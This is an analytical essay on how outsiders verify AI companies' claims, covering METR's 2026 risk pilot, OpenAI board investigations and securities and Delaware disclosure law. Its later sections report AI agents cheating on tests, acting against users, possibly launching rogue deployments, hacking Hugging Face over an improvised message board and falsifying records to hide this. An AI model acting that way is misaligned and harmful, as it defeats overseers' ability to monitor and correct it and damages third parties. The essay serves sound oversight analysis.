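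METR chooses the tasks and runs the models, so a developer cannot improve its result by changing what it counts. METR also publishes data that lets others redo the analysis. The results still depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

These tests cannot show how well agents do at a company's actual work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours. A curve through those two results crosses 50% at a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. For an 80% success rate, Naam puts the task length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and finds that projections based on METR's chart are more than 30 times too long.

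Part of the gap comes from how each side measures task length. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows a system well may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for such an expert, a task it rated at two hours could take METR's programmers twenty, which would account for most of the difference at the 50% level.

METR's tasks also differ from real ones, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences. A computer can score the tasks, they involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Research at a frontier developer often has all the features these tasks lack. METR's tests also cannot show how much of a company's work resembles these tasks, or whether researchers are waiting for computing power rather than for code.

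### What changes in a securities filing

Anthropic published its 90% figure in a filing ahead of a planned stock market debut, which increases its legal risk if the figure is wrong. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if that document misstated a material fact, meaning one a reasonable investor would consider important, or omitted facts needed to keep its statements from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. If a false figure appeared only in a blog post, investors suing for fraud would generally have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless.

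Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they made a reasonable investigation, so the banks' lawyers usually ask the company for a document supporting each factual claim. A file supporting the 90% figure therefore probably exists, which may not be true of most figures in company blog posts. The public would ordinarily see that file only if it came out in a lawsuit. SEC staff can also ask the company to justify a claim, and the SEC normally publishes such correspondence after its review ends. In its 2020 guidance on performance metrics, the SEC said it expects companies to define each metric, explain how they calculate it and disclose significant changes in method.

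The financial auditor is unlikely to have tested the figure. An auditor's opinion covers the financial statements and their notes. American auditing standards require auditors to read the accompanying text for conflicts with the accounts, but not to gather evidence for everything in it, and the accounts contain nothing that would conflict with a share of code. The banks usually get a separate "comfort letter" in which the auditor confirms certain numbers. Auditors generally limit these letters to numbers from records covered by the company's financial controls, which usually don't extend to a code repository.

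Liability also does little about vague definitions. "Over 90% of code contributions" could be accurate under a generous rule for crediting Claude. Even if a stricter rule gave 80%, investors would struggle to prove that the figure was false, or that it was misleading in a way that would matter to a reasonable investor. The filing is a good reason to believe that Anthropic did not make the number up, but a much weaker reason to believe that the number means what most readers will think it means.

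### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI once agreed to let outsiders verify a much bigger claim about its progress, that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, its largest early backer, had rights that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and under their earlier agreement OpenAI's board decided whether it had. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

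OpenAI was to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so each had a reason to challenge weak evidence from the other. The announcement did not specify who would choose the experts, what test they would apply or which records they could demand. Without a right to internal records, the panel would have had to rely on whatever OpenAI chose to show it.

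The panel no longer appears to have a significant role. In April 2026 the companies announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technological progress, so a finding of AGI would no longer end them. The companies have published only summaries of the agreement, so the contract could still give the panel some role.

OpenAI now decides for itself when it has reached such milestones. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The following month, its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. That result is consistent with the announcement because the definition allows human direction and sets no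 minimum success rate.

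## The OpenAI board and an investigation reported only orally

A company's own directors have much stronger rights to information than an expert panel or an outside evaluator. In November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they could no longer believe what he told them. He returned within five days, and the law firm WilmerHale then spent three months investigating the dispute. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that the firm delivered its findings in oral briefings and produced no written report.

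### What the directors knew and how they learned it

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The directors owed their duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. According to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) coverage of a later trial, Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, thought this structure could resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. The outside directors served part-time and depended on briefings from Altman, documents they thought to request, and employees willing to talk to them privately.

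Helen Toner, another director, told a podcast that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" when it launched in November 2022, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She later testified that she had seen screenshots there and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

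Altman said in May 2024 that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection and that he had talked to the board about release plans. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, said in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That may explain why nobody thought to announce the launch to the directors. Minutes of the board's meetings that autumn could show how much the directors had heard about the launch.

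Toner did check one spoken assurance against documents. In late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model, GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, which drew on Farrow's summary of his reporting. In an earlier account of the episode, published in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025, Keach Hagey wrote that the panel had approved one of three disputed features. Toner could catch the discrepancy because the panel's approvals were recorded and she asked to see the record.

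She could not have done the same for a release in India. Microsoft put out an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a safety review, and Altman did not tell the board, according to NDTV's *Pattern Of Lying*. The directors had the right to see the review records, but they could not ask about a release they did not know of. Hagey reported that they found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

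Hagey also reported that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go through the safety panel. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied having said so. At the trial, Elon Musk's lawyers put a harsher version to David Schizer, a former law school dean they had hired as an expert, in which Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer, assuming facts that Musk's side still had to prove, answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe.

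Any one of these episodes could have been an honest mistake, since a busy chief executive might misremember which of three features a panel had approved. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz recounted that Altman had talked to them about being a people pleaser and having changed over time. Toner complained that he could explain away every incident as harmless or misinterpreted, and that the board therefore did nothing for years. To distinguish carelessness from deception, someone had to compare many incidents and work out what Altman had known each time.

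In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents. He sent them to three other directors as disappearing messages, according to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*. In a deposition two years later, he said he had not sent the memo to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to end the directors' discussions if he learned of them. He also said that most of the screenshots came from Murati and that the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. The secrecy protected his sources, but it meant that the directors acted on a file they had not checked with Altman and were not ready to show anyone.

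When the board fired Altman, it told the public only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Employees and investors had no way to judge whether this was true. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and the investment firm Thrive suggested that it would complete a deal valuing OpenAI at \$86 billion only if Altman returned. Farrow and Marantz later read the memos and found an accumulation of small incidents rather than a single decisive one, which made the case against him especially hard to state in one sentence.

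### The WilmerHale review

The directors who resigned when Altman returned wanted an independent inquiry into his conduct. A special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It also announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and that he would return to the board. The announcement included a summary of the findings of about 400 words.

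According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down. The board had acted within its discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and his conduct "did not mandate removal". As Gerut noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted" its reasons for firing Altman. This means the directors believed he had not been candid with them, but not that they were right. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not mandate removal, which means only that the board was not obliged to fire him. That finding is compatible with anything from blameless conduct to fairly serious dishonesty. Someone close to the inquiry told The New Yorker that it had not found Altman to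 be "a George Washington cherry tree of integrity".

The summary also attributes the firing to a loss of trust and not to "concerns regarding product safety or security". Toner's account of the GPT-4 approvals is consistent with this if she was bothered by the false assurance rather than by danger from the features. But nobody can tell from the summary whether WilmerHale looked at those approvals, what Altman said about them, or whom the firm believed.

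In an interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that many legal experts found the lack of a written report extraordinary. He contrasted it with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long. The comparison is a little unfair, because those were listed companies in accounting scandals, and prosecutors and bankruptcy courts were demanding answers. OpenAI was private, and no law required it to publish anything.

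Defenders of the review say that it was independent and careful and did not need a formal report. This defense has some merit. The committee had one practical decision to make, whether to keep Altman, and its members could question the lawyers for as long as they liked. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had played no part in the firing. The number of documents and interviews also suggests a serious effort.

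The claim of independence is harder to assess. According to NDTV, before his return Altman had suggested to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, a new board of Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo, with "me as CEO and then Bret handles the investigation". The subject of the investigation therefore helped to choose the person who would oversee it, although this does not show that Taylor was lenient. A written report would have been especially useful here because readers could have judged the reasoning without having to trust the committee.

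### Why boards ask for oral reports

Legal risk is the usual reason for reporting an investigation only orally. American law protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied this attorney–client privilege to lawyers' interviews with employees during an internal investigation. The privilege covers speech and writing equally, so an oral report is no safer than a written one as long as the privilege holds.

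But companies can lose the privilege, most often by showing the advice to an outsider. In 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a party that had given privileged papers to prosecutors could not withhold them from its opponent in a civil suit. In Delaware, stockholders can sometimes obtain privileged papers by showing good cause. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Walmart to give a stockholder privileged papers about an internal investigation of alleged bribery. Written reports can also leak. If WilmerHale had listed every doubtful statement by Altman, with the evidence for each, the list would have been very useful to anyone suing OpenAI.

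OpenAI had good reason to expect lawsuits. Musk had filed his first, which he later withdrew, eight days before the company published the summary. But oral reporting doesn't entirely remove the risk of having to disclose notes. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge in Florida ruled that lawyers had given up the legal protection for their interview notes by describing them aloud to Securities and Exchange Commission staff.

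An oral report disadvantages everyone who was not at the briefing. Three new directors joined OpenAI's board on the day it published the summary, and more have joined since. They can ask colleagues what WilmerHale said, but they cannot read it. Memories of a briefing fade, and directors leave, as Summers did in November 2025. WilmerHale presumably still has notes of its interviews, but these contain evidence without the reasoning that led from it to a conclusion.

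A written report would have let regulators and the public check an allegation such as Toner's against the documents WilmerHale relied on and decide whether the firm's conclusion followed. The published summary came from the committee, so even its description of WilmerHale's findings is in the client's words. Financial auditors, by contrast, may not rely on spoken explanations alone to support their conclusions.

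The committee could instead have commissioned a written report, kept it privileged, and published the same summary. Later directors could then have read the report, and OpenAI could have chosen to release it if the dispute resumed. A written report would have carried some legal risk, but many companies accept that risk when they investigate a chief executive.

### Who may inspect a Delaware company's records

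OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit arm are both Delaware corporations. Under section 220 of the state's General Corporation Law, a director may examine a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role. To refuse, the company must prove that the purpose is improper. Directors can usually see privileged advice too, because the company's lawyers advise the board as a whole. However, a committee that openly hires its own lawyers can sometimes keep their advice to itself. A new OpenAI director could therefore probably see most of the 30,000 documents but might have to fight for WilmerHale's notes, and there is no written report to inspect.

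Stockholders have a narrower right to inspect records. They must state a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and offer some evidence that there is something to investigate. OpenAI's controlling nonprofit had no stockholders, so no one could use this right there. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a public purpose with investors' interests. Its investors now hold stock, so section 220 applies to them.

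Delaware had cut the right back seven months earlier. Courts used to decide case by case which records a stockholder needed. The March 2025 amendments replaced this with a list, which includes:

- the company's charter and bylaws
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action they took
- materials the board or a committee received in connection with its actions
- annual financial statements for the past three years
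- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers

Emails and text messages between executives are not on the list. But if a company lacks formal records, such as board minutes, the law lets a court order it to produce their "functional equivalent", which might well be emails. This provision resembles a 2019 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court let an investor in Palantir, a data-analysis company, see emails because Palantir had conducted the relevant business informally.

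The provision for missing minutes doesn't help much when the minutes exist but contain almost nothing. If a stockholder wants to know why a committee cleared a chief executive, and the minutes read "counsel reported on the investigation and discussion followed", the company can hand over that page, possibly with part of it blacked out as privileged. An oral report produces no other committee materials. Slides would probably count, though the company could claim privilege over them too. To get anything beyond the list, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that specific records are essential, which is hard to do without having seen them. A company with very thin minutes may therefore have to disclose less than a company with none.

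### What the Musk lawsuit uncovered

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and others, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable mission. He also owns a competing AI company, so his lawyers had an interest in making Altman look dishonest. But the lawsuit let them compel people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, which the directors had no power to do in 2023.

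Much of what the public knows about the firing comes from this case. Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Jurors also saw texts between Altman and Murati from when he was out of his job. He asked whether things were going in a good or bad direction, and she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Click2Houston (2026).

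The texts are good evidence of what the two of them wrote at the time, but not of whether the board's complaints were justified. The testimony addresses those complaints more directly, but it is less reliable because the witnesses were recalling conversations from several years earlier and some had helped to remove Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used their statements to challenge Altman's credibility when he testified.

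The trial did not examine the WilmerHale review. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026) reports that Musk asked the judge to keep it from the jury, arguing that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting his ability to examine the review's scope and independence. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed witnesses to mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied, because that would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". The judge also saw no basis for admitting the press release with the findings.

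OpenAI therefore could not use the review in its own defence. A written report might not have helped either, since the judge could have excluded it as hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. She excluded Hagey's article for that reason. But with a written report, OpenAI could at least have offered to let Musk's lawyers examine the reasoning.

On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims on that ground, as Fortune (2026) reported. The jury did not decide whether the allegations were true. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). Days after the verdict, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over depositions by Altman, Nadella and others from the Musk case in the copyright suits against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's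 *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

Litigation is a slow and haphazard way to learn how a board works. The public heard most of this testimony two and a half years after the firing, and only because a very rich former insider sued the company. He obtained the evidence even though his claims failed.

### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

State attorneys general supervise charities, so they can question a nonprofit without first showing that it has harmed them. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California law lets the attorney general demand documents and answers under oath from charities under the office's supervision. Both offices also had unusual leverage in 2025 because OpenAI wanted assurance that they would not oppose its restructuring.

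California's investigation lasted about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Delaware hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser for its own review, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The terms leave the nonprofit in control of the new corporation and confirm the powers of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Most of the terms on information are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

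| Who receives information | What OpenAI agreed to provide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the safety committee | A seat as observer at all meetings of the for-profit board and its committees, everything that board regularly receives, and anything else it receives on safety and security | Covers only what the board itself receives |
| California attorney general | Quarterly meetings with senior company staff; meetings with the nonprofit's mission committee twice a year | No required list of topics or documents |
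| California attorney general | 21 days' written notice, with all material facts, before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a few other major steps | Does not cover decisions about particular models |
| Both attorneys general | Advance notice of changes to the safety committee's authority (California) or significant governance changes (Delaware) | Only changes to the rules, not how OpenAI applies them |
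| The public | A report at least once a year on progress toward the mission | No required contents |

The memorandum excludes any oral understandings. It also records that the attorney general relied solely on information OpenAI had asserted to be accurate, and agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. This works like an attestation. The state did not verify everything OpenAI told it, but OpenAI would be in serious trouble if it had left out something important.

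The chair's right to information would not have fixed the problem that Toner described, because the chair, Zico Kolter, would receive nothing about a launch if managers didn't tell the for-profit board about it. The committee's approval right is more useful. Under the memorandum, the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety and security, so managers have to come to the directors, who don't have to guess what to ask for.

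There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He also said nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. The public would probably not know this without the lawsuit, and still does not know which models were involved or what worried the committee.

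The same campaign found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has its own staff. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval. It is also unclear whether managers told the committee about earlier failures to contain AI agents before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The campaign opposed the restructuring and may be inclined to treat a lack of disclosure as evidence of neglect, but OpenAI could answer most of these questions in its annual public report.

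The nonprofit board's independence from the company is also limited. For most of the first year, Kolter was its only member who did not also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in the memorandum, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. The other nine of the nonprofit board's 11 members still sit on the board of the company they oversee.

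The attorneys general may know much more about this than the public does, because OpenAI must meet with California's attorney general every quarter, though the memorandum does not require anyone to take minutes at those meetings.

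## METR's 2026 pilot inside four AI companies

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks of their internal AI deployment. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. Unlike the attorneys general who questioned OpenAI, METR has no legal power to demand anything from an AI company. The advocacy group Secure AI Now noted in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that no federal framework requires AI companies to let outsiders make such assessments.

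METR released the pilot's public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on May 19. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment withstand a serious effort by the company to find it and shut it down.

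### From questions to a public report

METR had mostly evaluated models one at a time, often around their release. In a November progress report, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a report on the industry. Regular assessments suit internal deployment better because they do not depend on a release.

In the pilot, METR built its own argument from evidence it had requested. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, it had instead worked from redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument (METR, 2025).

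METR first had to negotiate agreements with the companies, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy. It then questioned each company and assessed the models as they stood between February 16 and March 16. It could read the models' raw chains of thought, which developers often hide from customers or replace with summaries.

Because METR was working with four competitors at once, a leak could have given one company's secrets to another. METR (2026) described its precautions the day after the assessment window opened. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename. Such rules make companies more willing to share information, but they mean fewer METR staff can check a colleague's conclusions.

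METR next wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts about itself METR could publish, and could have a fact removed or anonymized. METR then wrote the public report, which Neal & Leroy put at over 300 pages, and sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, not for their approval. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to the companies' comments.

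In posts that appear in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that the companies "had no editorial control". Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports to a company for approval. In the pilot, a company could withhold particular facts about itself but could not rewrite METR's conclusions or veto the report.

### What METR tested and what the companies told it

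METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists the evidence behind each group of findings. METR produced some of this evidence itself, and the rest came from the companies or from public sources.

| Question | METR's own evidence | Evidence from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Benchmark results and eight open-ended challenge tasks | Descriptions of how staff use agents |
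| Would they attempt harmful actions? | Cheating that METR caught in its own tests | Incidents reported privately; information about training; the companies' own experiments |
| Is a model's written reasoning a good guide to what it is doing? | Tests of how well models do without written reasoning | Details of the models' architecture; statements about training |

METR could measure agents' abilities itself, without relying on anyone's description. One benchmark it used was MirrorCode, developed with Epoch AI, in which an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR found that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. It also found that agents had cheated in some long-task runs that looked successful, which a table of scores would not have shown.

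METR had to rely on the companies' statements about how they had trained their models. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Reasoning trained to look clear may be a poorer guide to what the model is really doing. An assessor cannot verify the companies' claim by querying the finished model, and would need the training code and records of what the training rewarded. The claim also doesn't rule out that a company trained the reasoning this way by accident, without noticing.

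METR could partly cross-check some of what the companies told it. For instance, it concluded that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This conclusion depended on information about the models' architecture, but METR also tested models on four benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. A surprisingly high score would have cast doubt on what a company had said.

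The report also documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR collected them from public documents such as system cards, the companies' private reports, and its own tests. The total therefore depends on what the companies noticed and chose to share. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour will have more incidents to report, so the count is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

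### Whether the models were the companies' best

In its executive summary, METR states that it had access to each company's most capable internal models at the time, but describes no check for stronger ones. It is safest to assume that METR also relied largely on the companies' word for this. This matters because METR's conclusion sets a limit on what agents inside these companies could do, and that limit might not have applied at a company that had held back a much stronger model.

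The phrase "most capable" is also somewhat vague. A company might leave out a model that is still in training, or one that only a few researchers can use, without thinking it had misled anyone. Anthropic's "Model 2", which the public learned about in August, shows that a developer can have a model stronger than any outsiders know of.

METR had some chance of noticing if a company had substituted a weaker model. It knew how the companies used AI and how fast they said their models were improving, so a model that fell well below the trend would have looked odd. Later releases offer another partial check. If a company launched a far stronger model in April than the one it had shared in March, METR could ask when staff had started using it.

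Proof would take much deeper access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which sets out the four assurance levels, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest using statistical signatures to confirm that the model an auditor tests is the one the company deploys. This would catch a company that swapped one known model for another, but not a company that never mentioned its best model. They expect even a level 2 audit to miss undisclosed training runs. They expect auditors to catch a major undisclosed run only at level 3, with a reliable account of how the company used its computing power.

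### The redaction summary statement

In a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, METR stated that, except where the report explicitly noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers cannot judge a redaction without seeing the missing text, but METR had seen it, so its statement partly solves this problem.

This statement doesn't show that the companies cut very little, since METR acknowledged that a number of interesting details were removed from the report without any note in the text. Those details supported the report's key claims, so the published case for them is probably somewhat weaker than the one METR could have made with everything it knew. The statement also cannot cover information that a company never gave METR.

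An unqualified statement from METR is informative only if METR would have qualified it when necessary. There is good evidence that it would, since it disclosed Anthropic's heavy redactions in its November report on the pace of research. The redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Evaluators are not always free to disclose redactions. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, they could not do so independently, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

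METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it called subjective, but readers may have other questions. Suppose a company told METR that AI had doubled the speed of its research but refused to let METR publish this. METR might reasonably decide that the figure didn't affect its conclusion about rogue deployments and leave the redaction unmarked. An investor or regulator would still want to know that a figure on the pace of research was missing. METR could have helped such readers by publishing the number of redactions and their general topics.

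### Silent exit

Companies could also withdraw from the pilot without the public finding out, at any point before they approved the release of non-public information. This approval came after the private reports, so a company could read METR's findings about itself before deciding whether to stay.

If companies can leave after seeing their private reports, this could badly skew which companies appear in the public report. Suppose five companies join, each independently has a one-in-five chance of a very bad private report, and any company that gets one leaves. The chance that at least one of the five has very bad results is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, but no such company would appear in the public report.

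METR has not disclosed whether any company left the pilot. It lists Amazon, along with the four participants, among the companies it has worked with to pilot frontier risk assessments. METR would be unlikely to name a company that had left silently, so Amazon probably took part in a separate or later exercise.

The companies' option to withdraw weakens the report as a survey of the industry more than it weakens the main conclusion, which covers only the four companies that stayed and was unflattering to them. But the option may also have affected what METR published about those four, because a company that could still withdraw and take its information with it had leverage in any dispute over redactions.

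### Dependence on company goodwill

METR openly attributed these concessions to its reliance on strong working relationships with AI companies. It wrote that this had influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. For example, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, and it creates a bias only if the evaluator is less strict with flattering claims. METR did not indicate whether it applied the same standard to both. Readers cannot check, because they don't know how many claims METR dropped or what they were.

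The lack of comparisons between companies is probably a bigger loss. METR gave each company a private report on its own risks, but the public mostly learned about the four as a group. A company with unusually poor safeguards therefore faced less pressure to improve them than it would have if METR had publicly ranked the four.

Donations provide most of METR's funding, and it accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant amount of free computing from the companies, in the form of tokens, the units of text that models process. The companies' main influence over METR comes from controlling access to their models, which METR couldn't replace with more money. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past evaluations and labels those of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 "no company involvement". METR could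 test these models without DeepSeek's help because the company had released them to the public, but it can't do the same with a model that exists only inside a company.

One reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems right for a voluntary exercise, although a favourable finding from METR is worth more to companies than their own assurances. Such a finding would be worth very little if people thought METR always gave in. METR has also criticised a company that gave it access. In November it concluded that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration of the company's research.

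### METR's defence and the level of assurance

METR stood by its conclusions and called the pilot an excellent step toward a process that others could repeat. It had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work with companies. METR said this access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It still wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

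This is a fairly strong defence of a first attempt. All four companies had to volunteer, so the likely alternative in early 2026 was no joint assessment, and the option to leave quietly may have persuaded a cautious company to start. The defence would be much weaker for a permanent arrangement, because a company with something to hide would benefit most from the same concessions. METR also deserves credit for openness, since readers know about the silent exits and the omitted claims only because METR described them in a footnote.

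The pilot belongs at about level 1 on the assurance scale, with some features of level 2. Brundage and colleagues, who included three METR staff, published the scale before the pilot began, so this grade comes from comparing the pilot with their criteria. METR's access to models and chains of thought, together with company statements about training, fits their description of level 1. The pilot's scope was broader, because METR looked at each company's use of AI as a whole rather than a single system. METR also received information about past incidents, which the scale associates with level 2.

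METR gathered its deepest evidence at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent several weeks testing the company's internal monitoring in a separate project that contributed to the report. But the pilot overall falls short of level 2, because the assessment window was only four weeks and METR depended on the companies for much of its information about training and monitoring. Its conclusion is therefore useful if the companies answered honestly, but it should not reassure anyone who suspects that one of them hid a model.

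METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. On December 5, METR's home page featured several later projects, each at a single company, including a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face. It featured no second report covering multiple companies.

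## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and should have had no contact with the internet or with each other, but about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on July 19, traced it to its own agents the next day, and told the public on July 21.

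On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs an attack that nobody at OpenAI noticed while it was happening. The investigators had to rely on records produced by the agents, and some of those agents had been trying to falsify the records.

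### Seven questions and a window of dates

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts it provided dated from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- how they collaborated
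- whether the benchmark itself contributed to the misbehaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question, which was reasonable. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be hacked in the way the task requires, and agents given impossible tasks tend to look for ways to cheat.

METR had published a proposal for such investigations the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder, METR wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The seven questions omit three of the proposal's topics: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was also out of scope.

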